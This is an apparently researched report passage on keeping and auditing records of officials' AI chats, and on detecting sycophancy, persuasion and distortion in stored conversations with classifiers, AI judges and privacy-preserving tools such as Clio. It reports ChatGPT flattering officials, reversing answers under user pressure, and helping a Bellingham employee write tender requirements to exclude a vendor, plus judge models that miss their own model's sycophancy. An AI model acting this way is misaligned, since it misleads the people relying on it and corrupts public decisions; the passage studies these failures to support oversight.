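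Some states take a broader view than the National Archives. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* tells state employees that their AI interactions in the course of their duties are public records, even on a personal account. In North Carolina, the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* discusses a case in which a city argued that a survey was not a public record because the survey was on the website of the consultancy EY and the city had only a hyperlink to it. The state's Court of Appeals rejected this argument on the grounds that it would create "a clear path to hide huge swaths of governmental work". A chat stored only on a vendor's servers is in much the same position as that survey.

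One argument for keeping and releasing fewer AI records is that doing so protects candour. Kentucky's open-records law lets agencies withhold drafts and notes, and *“Preliminary” by Policy?*, in the Kentucky Law Journal, gives the usual justification, that this protection encourages frank discussion among public employees. An official who expects every prompt to become public may stop asking the assistant to find weaknesses in the minister's plan, or may ask on a private phone. Chats also contain personal information, and an agency that kept millions of them would have to pay people to search and redact them.

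These are better reasons for limiting publication than for destroying transcripts. The ministry could keep its chats for several years, let an inspector general examine them under confidentiality rules, and still withhold most of them from the public. The transcripts could still leak, and some of the chilling effect would remain because officials may not want an inspector reading their prompts either, but auditors would have records to examine.

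Dille (2026), in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*, reported that two senior House Democrats were pressing for records of the president's AI use. A separate statute, the Presidential Records Act, governs those records.

### Logging duties in Europe and in finance

The European Union's AI Act instead bases its logging duties on what a system is for, so no official has to judge whether a particular chat was important. The duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that help judges research and interpret the law and those that assess people's creditworthiness.

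Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't expressly require the full text of prompts and answers. A court's vendor might therefore argue that a log of times, versions and errors is enough, but that log would be useless for finding a slant in notes on bail.

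Article 19 requires the company that puts the system on the market to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the institution that uses it. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

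Six months of records would be enough for a simple count at the ministry. They would cover about 10,000 comparisons, and the suspected lean would produce a surplus of 300, against chance variation of about 50. But these rules probably don't cover the ministry's assistant, because public procurement is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The credit category covers only individuals, so it would exclude the bank's loan to a firm. The court's bail notes are the most likely of the earlier examples to be covered, though a vendor could argue that its product does only preparatory work, which the Act can exempt.

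As of December 2026, none of these logging duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

American stockbrokers have had a stricter duty for decades. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, a broker must keep the communications it sends and receives about its business, including internal memos, for at least three years, and must keep them easily accessible for the first two. It must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate the original of any record that is changed or deleted.

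A broker must keep a message once someone sends or receives it, whether or not anyone later relies on it. The duty also covers messages left on an outside service. The SEC has fined dozens of firms because their staff discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps that the firms did not record. A prompt to an AI model may not count as a "communication", since the rule was written for messages between people. If a broker sends a client advice that a model drafted, the firm must keep the advice, but the rule doesn't clearly cover the chat that produced it. If a similar rule applied to the ministry and expressly included chats, the ministry would have to keep all 20,000 comparisons for three years.

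### What disclosed chats have shown

In March 2025, New Scientist published details of the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025) quotes the magazine's description of the request as "believed to be a world-first test" of whether such laws cover chatbots. Officials had previously kept ministers' search histories private because, according to The New World, a search does not produce new information. *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts* instead stresses that Kyle had used a government device.

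Kyle's published chats were fairly ordinary. *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, in The Independent, reported that Kyle asked which podcasts would reach the widest audience and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*, reported that Kyle also asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and that ChatGPT answered with a ten-point list of barriers. The chats are evidence that Kyle used ChatGPT, but they don't establish that it changed Kyle's mind. To find out whether the list shaped a policy, a researcher would need to compare it with what Kyle's department later proposed and with the advice that civil servants gave.

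A much larger release came from Washington State, where two public broadcasters obtained thousands of pages of chats through requests to nearly a dozen cities (Sanford 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). Everett and Bellingham responded fastest and most fully. Most of the chats were for mundane tasks such as debugging code, summarising meetings and softening the tone of emails, but others dealt more directly with government business. About half the sentences in a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a grant application fully or partly matched ChatGPT's text. ChatGPT also wrote all of a letter urging a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones, from a three-sentence prompt. The grant application failed, and the congressman has not sponsored the bill.

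Some of the chats show signs of the model's own tendencies. ChatGPT called officials' reports and policies "excellent" and "well-crafted", and praised a zoning proposal for a low-income part of Everett as "thoughtfully designed". But praise is sycophantic only if the work didn't deserve it, and the reporting doesn't identify a decision that the praise changed.

The case closest to influence on substance involved 29 public comments on Everett's development plan. ChatGPT reported that the comments revealed "significant concerns" about the pace of growth. The staff member who requested the analysis read them and saw general support for more housing. When challenged, ChatGPT thanked the staff member and promised a more accurate version. If nobody had checked, the city might have received a false account of what its residents wanted. The chat alone isn't enough to determine who was right, because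 a sycophantic model would also have backed down if its first answer had been correct. An auditor could find out by reading the 29 comments, if the city had stored them with the chat.

In *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025), Sanford reports that staff corrected most of the mistakes ChatGPT introduced into draft documents, which suggests that people were reviewing its work. But these were plain errors, such as invented laws and wrong percentages. Sanford also found that seven of the ten guiding principles in Bellingham's draft AI policy appeared to be partly copied from ChatGPT. That is stronger evidence of the model's effect on an official document than anything in Kyle's chats, although the city's IT director said that staff had vetted the text. The copied wording also doesn't prove that staff would otherwise have chosen different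 principles.

The release was incomplete and included no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used both ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so the chats weren't saved. Lund described the work as "transitory" and now makes sure to log in. Some of the released logs end with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export their history, which suggests that employees collected their own records. Any of them could have deleted an awkward conversation first. Records officers also redacted some chats, including one with code for tracking homeless encampments and one about an open police case, so the privacy objection to broad disclosure has merit.

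One set of chats led to an official investigation. *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (Sanford, 2026) describes how an employee preparing a tender for new utility billing software asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour one company, VertexOne, over another, Origin SmartCity. The employee later asked it to tailor a requirement to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT complied without objecting. At least 16 of the 350 requirements in the final document matched ChatGPT's text word for word. VertexOne won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million, with a bid about $1 million higher than Origin's.

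The preference for VertexOne came from the employee, who had written to a colleague before drafting the tender that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference" on technology. But ChatGPT had mentioned that Origin relied on another company's software, and the employee then asked it for a requirement that ruled this out. It is unclear whether the tender's wording changed the result. Every member of the selection committee, including the employee, gave VertexOne full marks in every category except cost, and they might have done so with neutral requirements.

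A procurement fraud lawyer told Sanford that whistleblowers usually expose such cases, because biased requirements tend to be technical and hard for outsiders to recognise. This case was unusually easy to find because the employee had stated the intention in a request to ChatGPT. Sanford told NWPB (2026) that the request stood out among thousands of pages. If ChatGPT had introduced a preference for VertexOne unprompted, the transcripts would have contained no such request.

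Washington's public records law made the discovery possible. Under the federal memo, an agency could have argued that the same chats never became records because they were in a ChatGPT account and nobody had captured them in an agency system. Even if they had been records, the agency could have called them intermediary records and destroyed them once the tender document was finished.

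## Detecting sycophancy and persuasion in a single conversation

The Bellingham employee's request to exclude a vendor was obviously biased. When the bias comes from the model, a reviewer with only one transcript has to find it in the answer. Human reviewers and classifiers can look for the same few signs.

### Signs in the text

The clearest sign of sycophancy is that the assistant reverses its answer after the user states a preference. Suppose an official asks which of two ambulance bids is better and the assistant recommends supplier B. The official replies, "I was hoping for A", and the assistant switches to A without citing a new fact. A reader can see that only the official's preference came between the two answers. But if the official states the preference in the opening message, there is no earlier answer to compare, and the reader would need to know how the model answers a neutral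 version of the question. A reversal can also be a proper correction, as it may have been when ChatGPT withdrew its account of the 29 public comments in Everett.

As the Washington chats showed, unearned praise is easy to spot only for someone who has seen the work. False precision is also hard to spot without the source material. If the assistant gives supplier A an 87% chance of delivering on time, a reader needs the retrieved documents and tool results to check whether any of them supports the figure.

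One-sided selection is harder to judge, because the reader has to know what the model left out. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, addressed this by listing 201 considerations across 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, and about two-thirds of the time they talked to a chatbot before making a final choice. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which of the listed considerations the chatbot raised in each of 10,022 conversations. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning.

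This slant is clear over thousands of conversations but not in one. Going by the study's figures, the chatbot typically raised about two of the seven or so considerations listed for each decision. An even-handed chatbot would raise two supportive points and no opposing ones about 25% of the time, and a chatbot with a 62% slant would do so about 38% of the time, so a single one-sided chat is weak evidence of slant. A slant also doesn't necessarily distort the decision. In this experiment, talking to the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, probably because they learned something useful even from slanted advice.

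People also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators applied a written rubric to 48 interactions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.67 on the final verdict and only 0.46 on whether the user had given the model a cue to follow. Agreement can be much higher on a yes-or-no question. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports agreement between an AI judge and individual annotators of 0.90 to 0.93, on a similar scale, on whether an answer was sycophantic, but only 0.28 to 0.48 on how the model's reasoning had drifted. Degrees of sycophancy are also difficult to judge. The AI judge in *FIGS* (2026), which tries to score sycophancy without penalising empathy, matched the human score exactly 62.8% of the time on a four-point scale.

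### How users notice

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. Many users recognised sycophancy by stock phrases, such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic" at the start of an answer. Others tested the model with things they already knew. One person proposed deliberately weak startup ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Users also compared its answers with other models, search engines and books, or noticed that it contradicted itself when they rephrased a question.

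In a single answer, the only visible signs of sycophancy are stock phrases such as compliments, which are probably the least harmful part. Some users said they had learned to skip them. Other ways of detecting sycophancy require outside knowledge or a second answer, which an auditor would also need. One user independently thought to compare a leading question with a neutral one. Asking whether bananas might have caused an illness produced a warning, while asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas produced a balanced reply.

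The forum can't show how often people miss sycophancy, since those who never noticed it had no reason to post.

### Contrastive Anchor Probing

In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the comparison with a neutral answer to produce labelled examples, a method they call Contrastive Anchor Probing (CAP). They chose 600 everyday topics in 12 areas, including diet, personal finance and the workplace. For each topic, they asked each of 17 models a neutral question 30 times about whether a given practice was good or bad. If at least 80% of a model's answers agreed, the majority view became its "anchor" on that topic.

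The researchers then asked the same question in new conversations where the user stated the opposite preference without arguing for it, again collecting 30 answers. An answer counted as sycophantic if it sided with the user against the anchor. For example, a model that consistently calls cleaning up after pets good might call it bad once the user says they would prefer not to do it. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled each answer by the side it took. Of the 10,200 combinations of model and topic, 9,682 had a stable anchor, giving 290,460 labelled answers at 30 per combination.

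The reversal rate ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. More capable models generally reversed less often. The rate also varied by subject, averaging 39% on education and 7% on the environment.

These rates probably include some answers that were not sycophantic. A topic could qualify even if a fifth of the neutral answers went against the anchor, so some of the reversals might have happened even if the user had stated no preference. In everyday advice, a bare preference is also often relevant, although Jiang and colleagues argue that it adds no relevant information. For example, whether an evening class is a good idea depends partly on whether the person wants to take it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) raises a related concern that tests that give the model a user's persona may confuse personalisation with sycophancy. The objection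 is weaker in the ministry case, because an official's liking for supplier A doesn't make its ambulances any better.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether a detector could recognise a reversal from the answer alone, without the question, the anchor or the name of the model. They had told the models not to mention the user's preference, so a detector couldn't succeed by looking for phrases such as "your preference is valid". They scored each detector by how often it rated a random sycophantic answer above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would score 50%.

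The best detector on average was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that the researchers trained on the labelled answers. It scored 70.1% overall and 88.1% on the Mistral models, but no detector scored above about 65% on the GPT or Gemini models. On GPT-5.6 Luna, every method was close to guessing. Two general-purpose models that were given instructions but not trained on those answers averaged 59.0% and 53.6%. Both were small and more than two years old, so a current frontier model might do better.

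Detectors trained on one family of models averaged 66.7% on that family and 59.5% on others. The best detector trained on all nine open models together scored 79.5% on the five GPT models, higher than the 65% for detectors trained on GPT answers in the main comparison. This suggests that varied training data helps, although the two experiments may not be directly comparable.

It is also unclear what the detectors learned. An answer that calls cleaning up after pets bad is suspicious whatever its style, so a detector could do fairly well by recognising unusual opinions. That wouldn't help when the choice is between two equally good bids, because neither recommendation would be unusual. But an overseer with a stored transcript has more information than these detectors did, because it includes the user's message as well as the answer.

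### Persuasion without flattery

A model can also change someone's mind without agreeing with them. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tried to separate the two effects in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Depending on the group, the model had instructions to hold the first view, to hold the second, or simply to discuss the question. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model. Everyone then answered the question again.

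Nobody had instructed any of the versions to persuade. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" version moved 0.96 points in its direction, and those who talked to the "too far" version moved 0.38 points in the other. The version with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This result is the closest to the ministry's problem, because the model shifted opinions in one direction without any visible instruction to do so. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model had a tendency of its own, but acknowledge that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer.

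The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to code the 452 transcripts for six rhetorical techniques, for sycophancy, and for whether the model addressed the user's reasons. The model introduced new evidence in 98% of "not far enough" conversations and 88% of "too far" ones. When arguing "too far", it hedged and changed the subject much more often, and it addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the users who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% in the "not far enough" group. A reader could see these evasions in a transcript, but they were more common in the "too far" version, which persuaded less.

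The coding found sycophancy in 98% of the conversations where the model had no assigned position and in about 87% of the others. People rated sycophantic conversations as closer to their own beliefs, more pleasant and more persuasive, but sycophancy was not associated with changes of opinion. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has influenced someone.

The finding that sycophancy did not change opinions is weaker than it looks. Going by the percentages, only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, so the comparison group is small. The researchers checked Gemini's coding against human coding on 19 transcripts, of which Gemini had coded only two as non-sycophantic. One human coder agreed on one of those two and another agreed on neither, so it is doubtful that the comparison group was free of sycophancy. The opinion shifts don't depend on Gemini's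 coding, since they come from random assignment and the participants' own answers before and after the chat. But Frantzi and colleagues could not have found the shifts from the transcripts alone, and institutions rarely survey their staff before and after each chat.

### The base-rate problem

A label that applies to 98% of ordinary conversations doesn't help an overseer decide which ones to read. But under a stricter definition, the cases become so rare that false alarms outnumber them.

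Suppose an institution has 1,000,000 stored chats, of which 1,000 are seriously sycophantic. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 would flag 900 sycophantic chats and 9,990 others. Only about 8% of its 10,890 flags would be correct, and it would miss 100 sycophantic chats.

These error rates are optimistic. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use what they remember about users, compared its sycophancy judge with human labels on 50 samples. The judge caught 81% of the sycophantic answers, and 83% of its flags were right. That 83% is far higher than 8% because 31 of the 50 samples were sycophantic. The judge also wrongly flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable answers (26%). With the same error rates on the million chats, it would flag about 806 real cases and 263,000 false ones, so only 0.3% of its flags would be right. Nineteen acceptable answers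 are too few to measure a false-alarm rate precisely, but even a much lower rate would produce far more false flags than correct ones.

An overseer can improve the odds by checking the flagged chats a second time. The result depends heavily on whether the second check makes the same mistakes as the first:

| Second check on the 10,890 flags | Real cases kept | False flags kept | Share of flags that are right |
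|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Independent classifier with the same error rates | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Similar classifier that repeats half of the false flags | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Person who misjudges one chat in ten | 810 | 999 | 45% |

At five minutes per chat, a person would need about 900 hours to read all the flagged chats, compared with more than 80,000 hours to read the full million. However, a second check can't recover what the first one missed. In all three scenarios with a second check, the overseer ends up with 810 of the 1,000 real cases.

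A second classifier applied to the same text may well misclassify the same polite phrases. A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as the bids themselves or the model's answer when someone replays the request without the user's stated preference.

### Judges that share the model's bias

Using one AI model to judge another is cheap enough for a million chats, but the judge may have the same fault. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors. A simulated student stated a misconception and then pressed the tutor to agree, for example by claiming to have it in their notes. Both models also judged all the answers, and the researchers settled the cases where they disagreed. About 14% of each tutor's answers were sycophantic.

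As a judge, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 322 sycophantic answers from GPT-5.2. It also flagged only 120 of Claude's answers, while the Claude judge flagged about 315. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore think the judges may differ mainly in how much reassurance they allow, rather than in favouritism towards their own models. An overseer who used only GPT-5.2 as a judge would have found no sycophancy in the GPT-5.2 tutor.

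Adding a second judge exposed this problem but did not remove it. The researchers also reviewed 98 answers that both judges had passed and found 10 of them sycophantic. At that rate, the roughly 3,900 answers that both judges passed would include about 400 sycophantic ones, in addition to the 640 or so that the study counted.

Such shared errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random errors would coincide a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. A ministry that uses a leading model from one provider to check a leading model from another may therefore get a less independent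 check than it expects. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between a judge model and the model it judges as independent verification.

A larger panel of AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because averaging their ratings doesn't remove the errors they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. An overseer who relied on the AI judges would think they had confirmed the self-description.

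The usual reply is that human-labelled samples can measure a judge's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. Let p be the share of chats that the judge flags, q₁ the share of sycophantic chats that it flags, and q₀ the share of other chats that it correctly passes. The estimated true share is then:

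θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example of a million chats, p is 0.01089, q₀ is 0.99 and q₁ is 0.90. The formula gives 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, the true rate of 1 in 1,000. An overseer could therefore learn the right total even when most of the judge's flags are wrong, but could not tell from the formula which flags are correct.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small labelled samples make corrected estimates unstable, and that sharing one calibration across several models is risky. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model separately. An institution would therefore need new labels when its provider replaced the model, and the labelled chats would have to resemble its real ones.

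A few hundred labels can be enough for common behaviour, but rare behaviour needs far more. Suppose people measure the judge's false-alarm rate on 1,000 chats they have labelled non-sycophantic. They should find about 10 false alarms, but could easily find 4 or 16 by chance. If they found 4, the formula would put the true rate of sycophancy at nearly 8 in 1,000, and if they found 16, it would give a negative rate.

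Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to label more than 200,000 non-sycophantic chats to narrow the estimate to between 0.5 and 1.5 in 1,000. They could get the same precision without an AI judge by reading about 15,000 randomly chosen chats. Only about 15 of those would be sycophantic, so the overseer would have a reliable rate but few cases to investigate.

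## Analysing millions of conversations without reading them

AI providers handle far more chats than their staff could read, and many users would object to staff reading them. In privacy-preserving usage analysis, language models read the chats and summarise many of them at once, so that people see patterns rather than individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose, and several later systems started from its design.

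### From chats to clusters

Clio first takes a random sample of chats and extracts "facets" from each one, such as the language, the number of turns or what the user asked for. Ordinary software can count the turns, but a small language model reads the chat to describe the request in no more than two sentences. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. If an official at the procurement ministry asked which of two named companies offered the better ambulances, the description might be "to compare two bids for emergency vehicles", which omits the companies' names.

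An embedding model then converts each description into 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm treats each set of numbers as a position and sorts the descriptions into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its descriptions, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. A million chats can produce thousands of clusters. A larger model names and describes each cluster after reading 50 descriptions from inside it and 50 similar ones from just outside. Further rounds arrange the clusters into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

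Clio protects privacy at four points. The instructions for the first descriptions forbid private information. Clio then discards any cluster with too few chats or too few separate accounts. The instructions for the cluster summaries also forbid private information. Finally, another model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any that score below 3. A summary that could identify a person scores 1, one that could identify an organisation scores 2, and one that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people scores 3.

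Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 chats that Claude had written in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. People who checked its work on real chats judged 96% of 200 descriptions accurate and found that about 3% of the chats in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. An AI auditor also checked a sample of 5,000 real chats for private information, and found it in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the cluster summaries. In a separate test, the auditor classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly.

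These are good results, but they concern what people ask about. When Clio groups chats by request, the ministry's comparisons fall in the same cluster whichever supplier the assistant recommended. To detect a bias toward one supplier, an analyst would need to add a facet for the recommendation. Clio's design allows this, because Anthropic drops the ban on proper nouns when a question has a fixed set of answers, such as a score from 1 to 5. A question with the answers "current supplier", "challenger" and "neither" would work the same way and keep names out of the summaries.

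Clio has already found patterns that no single chat reveals. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the chats broke Anthropic's rules, but the cluster was suspiciously large, and investigators found a network of automated accounts producing spam. The network was detectable because its requests were so similar, whereas the ministry's requests would look normal and the traces of a biased assistant would be in its answers.

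### A guarantee for each chat

Clio's privacy depends largely on models following instructions, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are difficult for a system that writes rich descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an outsider could sometimes recover a particular user's private information from the summaries of a Clio-type system. They tested the attack on a local copy using synthetic medical chats, not on Anthropic's live system. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It later commissioned an outside privacy audit, whose testers could not re-identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues thought the audit had assumed too weak an adversary.

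Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds however badly a model follows its instructions. Imagine running an analysis twice, once with a particular chat in the data and once without it. If every possible result is almost equally likely in both cases, nobody can learn much about that chat from the result. Formally, an analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one chat and any set of possible results E:

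Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one chat can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. Smaller values give stronger privacy. If δ is zero, including a chat can make a result at most about 10% more likely when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and 55 times as likely when ε is 4.

An analyst usually does this by adding random noise. Suppose the ministry wants to publish how often its assistant recommended a supplier, and the true count is 10,600. With an ε of 1, the published figure would typically be off by one or two, which is enough to hide whether any particular chat was in the data but barely changes the total.

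Written summaries are harder to protect than counts. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a simplified Clio with differential privacy at each step that uses the data. Its clustering algorithm releases only noisy centres, and the system skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of chats and chooses up to five keywords per chat from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the summary without access to the chats and so has no private details to leak.

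The ε for the whole pipeline is the sum of the amounts spent on clustering, keywords and cluster sizes. Liu and colleagues spent 1 on cluster sizes and varied the other two. They then measured how many of the topics in the ordinary summaries also appeared in the private ones:

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
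| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

Even the "high" setting has a total ε of 4, a fairly weak guarantee, and it loses more than nine topics in ten. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but could not determine which. This possibility should worry an overseer looking for something unusual more than a general loss of detail would. The overseer could not spot the problem from the summaries, since AI judges preferred the private versions in 62% to 70% of comparisons.

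The guarantee also covers each chat separately, so a person who has had 50 chats with an assistant gets much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's chats together as an open problem.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that is better suited to an overseer who knows what to ask. Analysts write their questions, and a model works out which attributes of the chats would answer them. Another model sorts each chat into categories under every attribute. The system then releases a table of artificial rows whose statistics resemble those of the real chats. Unlike cluster summaries, the table preserves relationships between attributes. Analysts of medical chats could see which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms, and an overseer could see which kind of supplier an assistant recommends for which kind of purchase. On a public collection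 of chats, an AI agent given only the privacy-protected output answered factual questions correctly 12.7 percentage points more often with this system than with the best earlier method.

Rare categories remain a problem because their counts fall below the privacy threshold. Chen and colleagues partly make up for this by using a model to suggest categories that are probably missing. A model can suggest that a set of medical chats includes some rare diseases, but it is unlikely to suggest that one ministry's assistant favours one maker of ambulances.

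### 1.5 million chats in one week

Most of this research describes what people use assistants for. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study something closer to influence. They analysed 1,499,397 consumer chats with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for three ways in which a chat could distort a user's thinking or behaviour:

- Reality distortion, where the user could come away with false beliefs. A severe example is an assistant that confirms a delusion about a government plot.
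- Value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, for example by asking it whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion, where the user lets the assistant take over decisions or actions that depend on the user's own values, such as writing a message that ends a relationship.

A transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does next, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for distortion, from none to severe. They separately looked for "actualised" distortion, where the same chat contained signs that the harm had occurred. For example, a user might report confronting an imagined conspirator or express regret for sending a message that Claude had written.

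The analysis had four stages. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out chats that were barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 chats. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one for the three distortions and for four conditions that might make them more likely, such as emotional vulnerability or treating the assistant as an authority. In the third stage, Opus described the relevant behaviour in each chat. Finally, Clio's clustering method grouped the descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of long quotations.

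#### How well the ratings hold up

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 chats on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus matched the human label exactly 74% of the time and came within one severity level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test because there are only four levels. A model that rated every chat "mild" would pass it on everything except the severe cases.

The screen kept almost 90% of the chats that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on any scale. Sharma and colleagues measured this on 5,000 chats that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down. The screen kept about 22% of all chats in that set but only 7% in the main sample. The two sets clearly differ, so the screen may have missed a different share of the relevant chats in the main sample.

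Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million chats, or about 1,140. It was the most common of the three types of severe potential, though each of the other two also appeared in more than one chat in 10,000. Actualised distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048% of chats (roughly 720), and actualised distortion of actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgments. They think the actualised figures are probably minimums, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant, and people with a false belief may never recognise it.

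Classifier errors could also make the figures too high. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened chats as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the total for severe reality distortion. Fifty labelled chats are too few to rule out such an error rate. The published confidence intervals, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for distorted beliefs, account only for sampling error. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

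#### What the distortions looked like

The patterns are more informative than the exact rates. Reality distortion came mostly from sycophancy, with Claude endorsing what users already suspected. False precision was the next most common source, and outright invention was rarer. Users usually asked for the validation and built on it, so their claims tended to grow during a chat. Action distortion mostly consisted of complete scripts that users seemed to send unchanged.

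Moderate or severe potential was most common in chats about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all chats. Some of the problems reached workplaces, so a ministry could face them too, even if its work seems closer to software development. In one cluster, Claude judged users' colleagues and managers to be "toxic" or "manipulative". Users accepted these judgments and made decisions based on them, including resigning or refusing to collaborate. Their employers would have seen the resignations without knowing about the chats.

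#### Approval and the rise over time

Chats with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did chats in which users had apparently adopted a false belief, and these users seem not to have noticed the harm. The share was well below average only where a distorted action or value judgment had actually occurred, probably because users often expressed regret in those chats.

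These ratings apply to whole chats, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, a provider that trained its models directly on such feedback might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and is used to help train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distortion and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't change the rate of distorting answers much, so the preference model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for these answers nor corrected for it.

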